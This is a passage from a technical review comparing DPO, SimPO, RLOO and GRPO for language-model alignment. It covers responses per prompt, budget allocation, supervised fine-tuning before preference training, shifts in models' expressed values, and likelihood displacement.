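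| N | Best response, above the mean | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 2.06 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 2.85 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 3.53 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 4.69 |

Each doubling of N, the number of responses per prompt, doubles the number to generate and score but brings a smaller gain than the previous doubling. The early gains look worthwhile, since better winners raised the win rate by more than 10 points in experiments by Pan and colleagues. When N is very large, the top-scoring response is more likely to be one that the scorer got wrong. If the scorer only marks responses right or wrong, a larger N doesn't improve the winner, but it makes a prompt more likely to have both a right and a wrong response and so yield a pair.

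Kalisz, Simons and colleagues (2026) varied N directly in *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget*, although their model predicts protein structures, not text. They gave DPO between 20 and 1,000 scored samples of one protein and paired samples above the median score with samples below it. With 100 samples or fewer, DPO did no better than drawing the same number from the model before DPO training and keeping the top tenth. With 1,000, the average similarity to the true structure was about 0.71 for DPO and 0.60 for keeping the top tenth. One protein corresponds to one prompt, so these samples were all of DPO's training data. The result is therefore better evidence that DPO needs plenty of data in total than that it needs many responses per prompt.

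### Using the whole pool

Selecting a pair discards the other responses. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, extend DPO to keep them. They put responses that score above the group's mean in an accepted set $Y^+$ and the rest in a rejected set $Y^-$. With DPO's implicit reward $\hat r_\theta$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPO}}=-\log\frac{\sum_{y\in Y^+}e^{\hat r_\theta(y)}}{\sum_{y\in Y^+\cup Y^-}e^{\hat r_\theta(y)}}$$

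With one response in each set, this is the ordinary DPO loss. For the example pool with scores of 1.0, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, the first update raises the probability of the top two responses and lowers that of the bottom two, weighting all four equally. A second version of the loss gives more weight to responses whose scores are far from the mean. Under both versions, the response scoring 0.7 gains probability, which it does not when the best response is paired with the worst or a random one.

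Gupta and colleagues prove that the bias from using only $n$ responses per prompt shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so quadrupling the number of responses halves it. They also report length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 up to about 17.5% higher than the best earlier method's, but that comparison is between whole methods and doesn't isolate the effect of the number of responses.

Sun and colleagues did isolate it, by changing K from 2 to 4 with the same starting model, prompts and stored responses. They used the leave-one-out loss and RPO-bwd, the generalisation of DPO. These are the win rates on held-out prompts, in per cent:

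| Loss on stored responses | 8B, K = 2 | 8B, K = 4 | 70B, K = 2 | 70B, K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPO-bwd | 69.1 | 70.2 | 78.7 | 77.1 |
| Leave-one-out | 63.3 | 60.1 | 72.1 | 76.1 |

Two of the four scores rose and two fell. On the AlpacaEval prompts, no score changed by more than a point. Once a scorer has picked a pair from a pool, training on the remaining responses as well seems to add little. This is not evidence about ordinary RLOO, because all the online runs used K = 4.

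### How K affects the noise in RLOO

RLOO subtracts the mean reward of the other responses from each response's reward. Suppose the rewards in a group are independent, with variance $s^2$. The mean of the other $K-1$ rewards then has variance $s^2/(K-1)$. It is independent of the response's own reward, so the two variances add:

$$\mathrm{Var}(A_i)=s^2+\frac{s^2}{K-1}=s^2\,\frac{K}{K-1}$$

The advantage has a variance of $2s^2$ at K = 2, $1.33s^2$ at K = 4, $1.14s^2$ at K = 8 and $1.07s^2$ at K = 16. A perfect baseline would leave $s^2$, so the baseline adds $s^2$ of variance at K = 2. Going from two responses to four removes two thirds of that added variance, while going from eight to sixteen removes only another 8% of it.

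Pass-or-fail rewards create a further problem. If every response in a group passes or every one fails, all the rewards are equal and all the advantages are zero. With a success rate of $p$, the probability of this is

$$p^K+(1-p)^K$$

| Success rate | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 0.8% | under 0.01% |
| 10% | 82% | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| 1% | 98% | 96% | 92% | 85% |

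The values for a success rate of 90% are the same as for 10%, since a group where every response passes is as uninformative as one where every response fails. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls such groups silent. They would still have some effect if the reward included a KL penalty, but Lambert notes that many recipes for reasoning models have dropped the penalty.

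Silent groups harm RLOO less than you would expect from these percentages. In a group of two, a correct response has an advantage of 1 if the other response is wrong and 0 if the other is also correct, so its average advantage is $1-p$, the same as at every larger K. For the same total number of responses, small groups therefore make the update noisier but not weaker on average.

GRPO differs from RLOO because it divides advantages by the group's standard deviation. A single success among 16 responses has an advantage of 1.0 under RLOO but about 3.9 under GRPO. At K = 2, both methods give advantages of +1 and −1 to a pair with one success and one failure, so GRPO results at that group size are also informative about RLOO.

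*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that, with pass-or-fail rewards and no clipping, GRPO's update is a positive multiple of the average over all pairs of one correct and one incorrect response. Each pair contributes an update in the same direction as DPO's. RLOO's update has the same form, with a multiplier of $\frac{m(K-m)}{K(K-1)}$ for a group of $K$ responses with $m$ correct. At K = 16, the multiplier is 0.06 for one correct response and 0.27 for eight. DPO with N = 16 would take one pair from each group and give both pairs the same starting weight, so it puts relatively more weight on hard prompts than RLOO does.

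### Dividing a budget of 64 responses

Suppose a developer can afford 64 responses per update. They could cover 32 prompts with two responses each, or 8 prompts with eight each. At a success rate of 10%, the two plans compare as follows:

| | 32 prompts × 2 | 8 prompts × 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of each advantage | $2s^2$ | $1.14s^2$ |
| Groups with a signal, on average | 5.8 | 4.6 |
| Responses in those groups | 11.5 | 36.4 |
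| Total advantage of the correct responses | 5.8 | 5.8 |

The first plan has a much higher share of silent groups, but because it starts with four times as many groups, it still gets a training signal from slightly more prompts. The second plan gives more accurate advantage estimates and gets a training signal from three times as many responses.

Which update is less noisy depends on how much prompts differ. Let $\sigma_p^2$ be the variance between prompts, and $\sigma_r^2$ the variance that one response would add with a perfect baseline. If a response's reward is unrelated to the direction of its gradient (a simplification), the noise with $P$ prompts is

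$$\frac{\sigma_p^2}{P}+\frac{\sigma_r^2}{P(K-1)}$$

The variance is $\sigma_p^2/32+\sigma_r^2/32$ for the first plan and $\sigma_p^2/8+\sigma_r^2/56$ for the second. The second plan, which uses groups of eight, has lower variance only if $\sigma_r^2$ is more than seven times $\sigma_p^2$.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) also favours more prompts when every response costs the same. Its refined formula for the best K (never below 1) separates the cost $c_x$ of reading a prompt, which the system pays once per prompt, from the cost $c_y$ of writing a response:

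$$K_{\text{best}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{c_x\,\sigma_r^2}{c_y\,\sigma_p^2}}$$

If reading the prompt takes a tenth as much compute as writing a response, the variance ratio would have to be 640 to justify K = 8. But the formula is for estimating an average reward. It doesn't account for the leave-one-out baseline, which needs at least two responses, or for how one update affects the next.

### Experiments with small groups

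The experiments that brought RLOO to preference training in 2024 fit the variance formula fairly well. Ahmadian and colleagues trained models with about 7 billion parameters on summaries and on helpful and harmless chat. They compared RLOO with plain REINFORCE, whose baseline was a running average of past rewards, and with RAFT, which imitates only the highest-scoring response. GPT-4 compared the results with reference responses, giving these win rates in per cent:

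| Method | Responses per prompt | Summaries, Pythia | Chat, Pythia | Chat, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1 | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO | 2 | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO | 4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RAFT | 2 | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 |
| RAFT | 4 | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |

Going from one response per prompt to two raises the average from 54.6% to 61.3%. Going from two to four adds only 0.6 points and lowers the score on one of the three tasks. RAFT gains 3.4 points from the same increase, as expected, since it depends on having a good response to select.

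Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, compared GRPO at K = 2 and K = 16 on maths problems. The table gives single-attempt accuracy averaged over five benchmarks, in per cent, and training time in hours:

| Model and training set | Untrained | K = 2 | K = 16 | Hours, K = 2 | Hours, K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, MATH | 18.1 | 33.4 | 34.3 | 2.1 | 8.5 |
| Qwen 7B, MATH | 21.3 | 40.4 | 39.9 | 2.4 | 9.3 |
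| DeepSeek 1.5B, MATH | 33.3 | 42.2 | 43.8 | 7.1 | 38.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B, DAPO-Math | 18.1 | 33.9 | 35.9 | 2.1 | 13.3 |
| Qwen 7B, DAPO-Math | 21.3 | 41.7 | 42.9 | 3.6 | 17.7 |

Wu and colleagues report that pairs reach 98.1% of the performance with 12.5% of the responses and 21% of the time. The 98.1% includes what the models could do before training. Pairs still keep about 94% of the improvement in single-attempt accuracy on average, and 85% with the DeepSeek model.

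Small groups may fail on hard problems, because two attempts rarely include a success. Wu and colleagues respond that eight visits with two attempts each are at least as likely to find a correct solution as one visit with 16, provided the policy doesn't get worse between visits. This assumes the same total number of attempts, but their K = 2 runs made only an eighth as many as their K = 16 runs. On AIME 2025, their hardest benchmark, the DeepSeek model solved 46.8% of problems at least once in 32 attempts after training with pairs, and 56.4% after training with groups of 16. That gap is only about three problems, and the Qwen models showed no consistent difference.

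In a longer run, Wu and colleagues sampled again whenever both responses in a pair received the same reward. With this change, K = 2 overtook K = 16 in less time. Replacing groups with equal rewards also shifts the mix of prompts towards those of medium difficulty, since their responses are most likely to differ in reward.

Studies of other on-policy methods mostly find small gains above 8 responses per prompt. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), GRPO's final scores on a coding benchmark were 15.6%, 15.3% and 15.4% with groups of 8, 12 and 16 responses. *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports success rates of 95.0% with 8 attempts per group and 97.7% with 16 on household tasks in a text-based simulation. *Contrastive Reinforced Policy Optimization via Privileged Self-Distillation* (2026) tested the widest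 range of group sizes, using its contrastive method on web-search questions. Accuracy was 24.8% with 1 response, 32.4% with 4, 34.2% with 8 and 34.9% with 16. Every run had the same number of updates, so runs with larger groups also trained on more data.

### Larger groups in long runs

With enough compute, the best number of responses per prompt can be in the hundreds. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours to study how to divide a fixed number of responses between prompts, responses per prompt and updates. They trained mainly Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on maths problems with GRPO, using 8 to 2,048 responses per prompt and 32 to 1,024 prompts per update.

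With small groups of responses per prompt, scores rose quickly and then levelled off, while larger groups raised scores more slowly but to a higher level. On problems that the starting model solved 30% to 60% of the time, the best group size, K, rose with the budget up to 512, and 2,048 was no better. On problems it solved at most 6% of the time, the best K stopped rising earlier, and using 512 lowered the final score.

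Cheng and colleagues explain that extra attempts at a problem the model almost never solves are mostly wasted. Smaller groups leave more of the budget for repeated updates on the problems it sometimes solves. The formula for silent groups might suggest instead that hard problems need the largest groups. The best K also depended on the goal. Larger groups increased the share of problems solved at least once in four attempts on the hard set, and the share solved all four times on the easier set.

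The number of problems per update mattered less than the group size, K. On the easier set, varying K changed the score by 9.2%, while varying the number of problems changed it by 1.9%. On the hard set, the effects were 3.1% and 2.2%. This seems to contradict the theory that favours more prompts. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to interference, where an update that helps with one problem hurts performance on another. At the same total budget, groups of 128 spread the improvement more evenly over the problems than groups of 8. The noise formulas cover only a single update, so they can't include this effect.

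These results are compatible with K = 2 performing well. With 32 problems and K = 512, each update uses 16,384 responses, so the 1.2 million that Wu and colleagues generated for K = 16 would be enough for only 73 updates. Cheng and colleagues never tried K below 8. With the total batch size fixed, they found that covering more problems worked better in runs with few updates, while larger groups worked better in runs with many. The best K varied between models and was lower for small datasets. With 500 training problems instead of 6,000, it peaked at 256, and groups of 512 led to overfitting.

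### What extra responses cost

Generating responses often takes longer than training on them. For the coding agents in *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (2026), each round of GRPO took 60 to 105 minutes to sample responses and 30 to 75 minutes to update the model. The computers that ran the agents' code limited the speed of sampling, so faster text generation would have helped little.

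When text generation is the limit, the cost of a larger group depends mostly on its longest responses. *DARTS* (2026) models the time for a group of $M$ responses generated in parallel, sorted by length $l_1\le\dots\le l_M$ with $l_0=0$:

$$T=\sum_{m=1}^{M}(l_m-l_{m-1})\,t(M-m+1)$$

Here $t(b)$ is the time to add one token to each of $b$ unfinished responses. Generating responses of 100 and 300 tokens together takes 100 steps of $t(2)$ each, then 200 steps of $t(1)$ each. A GPU can often extend several responses almost as fast as one, so a few more add little time unless one of them is very long.

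Larger groups need more memory during generation, because the model stores intermediate results for every token so far. For Llama 3 8B, these take about 0.13 MB per token, so 64 responses of 1,000 tokens fill about 8 GB. The update needs little extra memory, because once RLOO has the advantages, it can process the responses one at a time and add up their gradients. Ahmadian and colleagues point out that RLOO also keeps one fewer model in memory than PPO, because it has no separate model for predicting rewards.

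DPO with N = 16 generates and scores as many responses as RLOO with K = 16, but each DPO update processes only two of them. DPO can also reuse the stored pairs in later passes or other training runs.

### When useful responses are too rare

Giving every prompt the same number of responses wastes some of the budget. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) gives an example with eight responses per question. The hard question gets no correct responses and so contributes nothing, while the easy one gets more responses than it needs. *Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training* (2026) varies the number by prompt and by pass over the data, within the same total. The algorithm in its successor, *CERO* (2026), estimates how informative more responses to a prompt would be from a running count of that prompt's successes and failures. It compares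 that estimate with a threshold that rises when training uses the budget too fast. For RLOO, such a rule has to fix K before sampling, because stopping as soon as a correct response appears would bias the gradient estimate.

No allocation rule helps much if the policy almost never produces a useful response. In *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026) derive an upper bound on the share of the initial coverage gap that remains after $T$ rounds of training with $K$ responses each. The bound is $(1-p_{\min})^{KT}$, where $p_{\min}$ is the lowest chance of sampling a useful response. It depends on $K$ and $T$ only through the total number of responses, so one round of 16 gives the same bound as eight rounds of 2. After 16 responses, at most 19% of the gap remains if $p_{\min}$ is 10%, but up to 98% may remain if it is 0.1%.

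Their experiments followed this pattern. On grade-school problems, which the starting model solved more than 70% of the time, DPO and a pairwise loss of their own both reached 100%. On AIME problems, where the starting model's success rate was 0%, both reached only about 12%. They also report confirming, at least qualitatively, that GRPO fails when the success rate is low.

DPO can avoid this limit if someone supplies the good responses. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to follow evidence in the prompt that contradicts what it has memorised. They used five versions of GRPO with groups of eight responses, and DPO with 4,500 ready-made pairs. The untrained model followed the evidence in 55.8% of test cases, the GRPO models in 56.3% to 59.5%, and the DPO model in 64.6%. On a test similar to its training pairs, DPO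 raised the rate from 58.6% to 96.4%.

On the GRPO training prompts, 61.3% of groups were silent. That may not be the main reason for the small gains, because four of the five versions didn't directly reward following the evidence. The main version raised the score it did reward from 44.2% to 56.3%. The fifth version directly rewarded the answer given in the prompt but gained only 0.8 points. Gupta and Gupta also fine-tuned the model on 200 examples before GRPO to test whether more frequent useful responses would help. The share of prompts with at least one useful response in eight rose from 38.0% to 45.3%, but about 62% of groups were still silent, and GRPO then added only 0.1 points.

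## How does an initial supervised stage change the comparison?

All three methods benefit from some supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but they depend on it in different ways, and too much of it can hold back on-policy training. In one study, DPO improved with more SFT beforehand, while GRPO did worse after five SFT passes than after three. The experiments that vary the SFT stage use GRPO or PPO as their on-policy method, not RLOO. Applying their results to RLOO is therefore an inference, based on RLOO, GRPO and PPO all using responses sampled from the model being trained.

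### What SFT changes for each method

In DPO, the SFT model usually becomes the reference model, so SFT affects the optimal policy as well as the starting point of training. The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds between two responses by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward. With a difference of 0.9 and $\beta=0.1$, the multiplier is about 8,100. If the reference model generates the better response a millionth as often as the worse one, the optimal policy generates it less than 1% as often. If SFT raises the reference model's odds to a thousandth, the optimal policy generates the better response about eight times as often as the worse one.

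RLOO has the same optimum as DPO when it uses the same KL penalty and reference model, but it must also sample the better response to learn from it. With eight responses per prompt, raising the success rate from 1% to 10% cuts the share of groups whose responses all get the same reward, and so provide no reward signal, from 92% to 43%.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using SFT before reinforcement learning to teach a 501-billion-parameter language model to admit when it didn't know an answer. The starting policy rarely did so, which would have left reinforcement learning with few abstentions to reward. The SFT set contained 66% abstentions and 33% correct answers. Reinforcement learning then gave 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer, so answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the model was more than 50%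 likely to be right.

SimPO has no reference model, so SFT doesn't change what its loss aims for. The starting point is its only anchor.

SFT also moves the policy closer to a stored pool of responses if it trains on similar responses, and can move it further away if it trains on different ones. This distance matters for any method that trains on the pool, but not for RLOO with fresh responses. A controlled comparison should start every method from the same SFT model, but that model may not suit them all equally well.

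### How much SFT a pairwise loss needs

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, added an SFT stage to two methods designed to do without one. ORPO combines imitation of the winner with a pairwise preference term. ASFT also imitates the winner, but it pushes the winner up and the loser down separately instead of comparing them. The researchers trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model on UltraFeedback, using the same dataset for SFT and for preference training. These are the win rates in per cent:

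| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| ORPO from the base model | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| SFT, then ORPO's preference term | 24.1 | 15.3 |
| SFT, then all of ORPO's loss | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| ASFT from the base model | 14.5 | 7.5 |
| SFT, then ASFT's preference term | 16.4 | 10.6 |
| SFT, then all of ASFT's loss | 11.4 | 7.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 23.4 | 17.5 |

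ORPO roughly matched DPO when it followed a separate SFT stage and dropped its imitation term. With the term included, SFT followed by ORPO did no better than ORPO from the base model. Perhaps the term keeps pulling the model back towards responses it has already learned to copy. More training doesn't explain the gain, because the runs from the base model could use two passes over the data to keep the budgets similar.

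To find out how much SFT is enough, Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned seven copies of the base model on between 1% and 100% of UltraChat, a set of about 208,000 conversations. They then applied eight preference losses, including DPO and SimPO, to each copy and to the original base model. Every loss did worse on the base model than after full SFT. Increasing the share of conversations from 3% to 5% more than doubled the final AlpacaEval score, and 10%, or about 21,000 conversations, gave nearly the full benefit.

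Each method's settings were chosen using the model trained on all the conversations, which favoured that model. The finding that 10% is enough is therefore fairly reliable, while the base model's poor results may partly reflect unsuitable settings. With full SFT and a wide search for settings, DPO and SimPO had similar length-controlled scores of 26.8% and 27.7%.

The source of the SFT responses matters as well as their number. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on correct maths solutions, some from a larger model, Qwen3-14B, and others from a copy of Qwen2.5-7B already trained with GRPO. Both sources raised maths scores about as much as GRPO did, but the gains from the GRPO-trained copy's solutions carried over better to other kinds of reasoning. A mixture with 30% from the larger model did better still.

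SFT still trailed GRPO outside maths when trained on one solution per problem. It caught up when Hou and colleagues trained it on as many responses as GRPO had used, about 138,000, including wrong ones. They compared SFT and GRPO as alternatives, not as successive stages, and their best SFT data required an earlier GRPO run.

### Bringing the policy closer to another model's pool

If another model wrote the pool of responses, a developer can fine-tune the policy on the winning responses before starting DPO. Rafailov and colleagues recommended this in 2023 for cases where the model that wrote the pairs isn't available as a reference.

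Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, compared three ways to train Qwen3-VL-30B, a model that answers questions about images: plain DPO, DPO with a small imitation term added to the loss, and SFT on the winning responses followed by DPO with the SFT model as the reference. The preference pairs came from MMPR, a dataset gathered for a different family of models. The SFT-first run was the most stable and reached the lowest final loss and the highest reward accuracy, which is the share of pairs where the winning response has the higher implicit reward. Plain DPO converged slowly. With the imitation term, the loss fell quickly, slowed down and then sped up again, perhaps because the model first had to adjust to the format of the responses.

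Yu and colleagues call the SFT-first run an approximation of on-policy training, but they report only training curves for this comparison, not benchmark scores. Each run measures implicit reward against its own reference model, so a lower loss shows only that the pairs were easier to separate from that starting point. It doesn't show that the finished model writes better answers. In the experiment by Xiao and colleagues, the pairs with the lowest training loss didn't produce the best model.

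SFT on the winners also doesn't make the pool fully on-policy. It makes the winners more probable, but does the same for the losers only to the extent that they resemble the winners. Training on the losers too would match the policy to the pool more closely, but would teach the model to write bad responses. Once DPO starts to change the policy, the pool becomes more off-policy, as any fixed pool does.

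In other runs, Yu and colleagues compared DPO with and without the imitation term across several kinds of task. The term usually made results worse, which agrees with the ORPO experiment. It helped where the model had learned a faulty approach that needed correcting, such as giving a total before counting the objects one by one.

### More SFT helped DPO but eventually hurt GRPO

In *From SFT to RL*, Li, Yu and Wang (2026) varied the length of the SFT stage before both kinds of training. They taught Qwen3-4B to find security flaws in C and C++ code. During SFT, the model imitated correct explanations by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, for up to five passes over the data. Each test item paired flawed code with its repaired version, and the model scored only if it found the flaw in the first and recognised that the second no longer had it.

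DPO scored lower than ORPO when both started from a model trained with one pass of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but higher when they started from one trained with five. The change from one pass to five raised DPO's single-attempt score by 34.9% in relative terms and ORPO's by 14.5%. In the study's final comparison, DPO scored 16.9% and ORPO 15.1%. If both of those models started from five passes, the corresponding scores with one pass were about 12.6% for DPO and 13.2% for ORPO.

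Li and colleagues conclude that DPO depends more than ORPO on a good SFT model. That fits DPO's use of the SFT model as its reference, but the preference pairs may also have contributed. DPO's pairs came from the SFT model, which wrote eight responses per prompt, whereas ORPO's typically come from a teacher model, so a better SFT model could also have given DPO better pairs. Some of the increase also came from SFT, since the starting model improved with every pass. The researchers didn't test SimPO, which would have the same better starting point and pairs but uses no reference model.

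GRPO also did much worse without SFT, but its improvement over the SFT model shrank as the SFT stage grew longer. Its single-attempt score was 9.1% lower in relative terms after five passes of SFT than after three, and the share of items it solved at least once in eight attempts fell sharply. Li and colleagues used no KL penalty in GRPO, so no reference model constrained the policy. SFT could affect GRPO only through the starting weights, and so through the responses the policy was likely to sample.

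The study illustrates the loss of exploration with a flaw in the Linux kernel, where the code fails to check whether a request for memory succeeded. After three passes of SFT and then GRPO, the model considered that the request might fail and found the flaw. With five passes of SFT before GRPO, it missed the flaw. This is a single example, and the study covers only one model and one task.

GRPO still performed best of the training methods compared, solving 21.1% of items in a single attempt. It also used a more detailed reward than the right-or-wrong labels used to form DPO's pairs. The GRPO experiments took about 384 GPU-hours in total, compared with 16 for all the SFT and preference runs.

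### Why equal SFT scores can hide different prospects

When SFT makes a model's responses too similar, their scores move closer together, which weakens RLOO's updates more directly than DPO's or GRPO's. If the four responses in the example pool score 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 instead of 1.0, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, the average is still 0.55, but the gap between one score and the next shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1.

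| Weight at the first update | Wide spread | Narrow spread |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO, best response | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| RLOO, second-best response | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| GRPO, best response | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| GRPO, second-best response | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| DPO (β = 0.1), best response paired with the worst | 0.05 | 0.05 |

RLOO's advantages fall to a third of their former size. GRPO's advantages stay the same because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, but any random error in the scores now counts three times as much. DPO's first update is also unchanged, although the scorer is more likely to have ranked the pair wrongly when the gap between the two scores is narrower.

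Reflection AI used the spread of rewards to forecast how much a model would gain from GRPO. The approximation is

$$\frac{dR}{dt}=c\,\sigma_R$$

where $R$ is the average reward, $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of rewards within a group, and $c$ is a constant for the training recipe. After fitting $c$ on one run, the developers predicted gains on each part of the reward across 318 runs. The predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. Predictions from the pass@k ceiling, which depends on the best of several attempts, had a correlation of only 0.46.

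The formula was tested only with GRPO, but it suggests that RLOO is more sensitive than GRPO to lost diversity. RLOO's advantages are GRPO's multiplied by the group's reward standard deviation and a constant, so by the same reasoning its gain would be proportional to $\sigma_R^2$. In the example, the predicted gain falls to a third for GRPO and to a ninth for RLOO. The Adam optimiser would offset part of that reduction if the spread of rewards narrowed on every prompt.

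A related formula describes how a particular behaviour spreads. If it appears in a fraction $p$ of responses, and its rewards are $g$ standard deviations above those of the alternatives, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p}{1-p}\approx 2c\,g\,p(1-p)$$

The log-odds of a behaviour found in half of the responses rise about 25 times as fast as those of an equally well-rewarded behaviour found in 1%. A behaviour that SFT has removed completely can't grow. The developers used these forecasts to choose filters and changes to the reward that would counter unwanted behaviours, such as excessive formatting.

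These formulas imply that two SFT models with the same average score can differ in how much they stand to gain from reinforcement learning. Both sets of responses in the example average 0.55, but the forecast is higher for the more varied set. Choosing an SFT model by its average score alone could therefore mean rejecting the one with more room to improve.

### Dividing an annotation budget

Money spent on SFT examples isn't available for preference data. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, examined how to divide a fixed number of examples between the two stages. They gave SFT 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the budget and used the rest for DPO or GRPO. They tested budgets of up to 15,000 examples and models of up to 14 billion parameters on grade-school maths, instruction following, summarisation and general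 helpfulness.

Many different splits worked about equally well. On most tasks, the splits that reached at least 90% of the best score covered 55% to 75% of the possible range. The pattern was similar for DPO and GRPO, though GRPO's results fluctuated more.

A 10% tolerance is generous, however. If the best split solves 80% of problems, one that solves 72% still counts as near-optimal, and that 8-point difference exceeds most gaps between DPO and SimPO on chat benchmarks. The near-optimal range also tended to widen with model size, but Wang and colleagues point out that this may be partly because larger models usually have higher best scores, which makes a 10% tolerance larger in points.

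They suggest testing the five splits on the smallest model in a family, using the full budget intended for the larger model, and then training the larger model with the split in the middle of the smallest model's near-optimal range. In their tests with models from 1 to 8 billion parameters, this split came within 5% of the larger model's best score in 94.3% of cases, and within 10% in 97.1%. Because the near-optimal ranges are so wide, an even split would probably have succeeded often too.

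SFT examples usually cost more than preference labels, so they also simulated SFT examples that cost up to ten times as much as DPO pairs. The near-optimal range generally became even wider. They left splits with no SFT out of this test because those consistently did worse than the others, so the flexibility applies only among splits that include some SFT.

The researchers excluded budgets below 5,000 examples because the results were too noisy, so they can't confirm an earlier finding they cite, that SFT should get most of the budget when data is scarce. They also measured the budget in annotated examples rather than computing time, which leaves out the computation needed to generate responses for GRPO. They did not test SimPO or RLOO.

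### Which stage sets a model's expressed values

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions that models expressed during SFT and then during PPO, DPO or SimPO. They used Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and asked them 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive of the topic, opposed to it or neutral.

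SFT changed these opinions quickly, in a direction that depended on the data. Fine-tuning the 3-billion-parameter Llama on WildChat raised the share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, with most of the rise in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic instruction dataset, raised the neutral share by only 1 point but the supportive share by 15. These shifts matched the leanings of the datasets. Among responses on related topics, 72% were neutral in WildChat and 67% were supportive in Alpaca.

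The researchers then trained the SFT models on UltraFeedback. The table gives the change in each kind of answer in percentage points, in the order support, neutral, oppose:

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5, −5, +1 | +7, −13, +6 | +11, −10, 0 |
| Immigration | +11, −10, 0 | +2, −12, +10 | +18, −17, −1 |
| Climate change | +20, −18, −1 | +1, −10, +10 | +27, −24, −3 |

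The table shows some substantial shifts in values from preference training, although Bhatia and colleagues conclude that it changes them little or not at all. SimPO increased support on climate change by 27 points, not far below the 38-point shift from SFT. On the same dataset, DPO mostly turned neutral answers into opposing ones, while PPO and SimPO turned them into supporting ones, so the direction of change depended on the method.

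Most UltraFeedback pairs differ more in style than in opinion, so they carry little information about values. To provide a clearer signal, the researchers had another model write a supporting and an opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts. They trained once with the supporting response as the winner and once with the opposing one. When the supporting response won, the 3-billion-parameter Llama's support for immigration rose by 53 points with DPO, 15 with SimPO and 0 with PPO. When the opposing response won, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition, and PPO again left its opinions almost unchanged.

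DPO's uneven result is consistent with how it adjusts the reference model's odds. Multiplying the odds by ten raises a stance from 50% of answers to 91%, but raises one that starts at 5% to only about 34%. Bhatia and colleagues instead argue that DPO's gradient is strongest when the reference model already favours the preferred response. That can't explain the first update, because DPO gives every pair the same weight at that point.

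The learning rate and length of training may do more than the margin to explain SimPO's smaller change. The paper attributes the smaller change to the margin, on the grounds that the training signal fades quickly once the winner is far enough ahead. But changing the margin made little difference in the paper's tests, and a pair that reaches the margin still has half of the maximum weight.

PPO's KL penalty probably kept the model's opinions from moving, because they shifted further when the penalty was weaker. It's less likely that PPO had too few supporting answers to reward, since the SFT model already wrote plenty of them. RLOO can use the same penalty, so a strong one would probably preserve the SFT model's opinions too, but the study didn't include RLOO.

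## What side effects does each method have?

DPO and SimPO can both make the preferred response in a pair less likely. RLOO's main side effect is over-optimisation, in which the policy learns to write responses that the reward model overrates. Offline methods over-optimise too, because stored pairs cover only some of the responses a model can write. Most of the evidence on diversity and safety is about DPO and PPO, not SimPO or RLOO.

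### How the preferred response loses probability

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between two implicit rewards. In the earlier example, the best response's log-probability rose from −96 to −93 and the worst one's fell from −42 to −45, which gives a gap of 0.6 at $\beta=0.1$. The loss would be the same if they had fallen to −100 and −52. Both responses would be less likely than before, and the probability they lost would have gone to other responses. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls a fall in the preferred response's probability during such training likelihood displacement. It is benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

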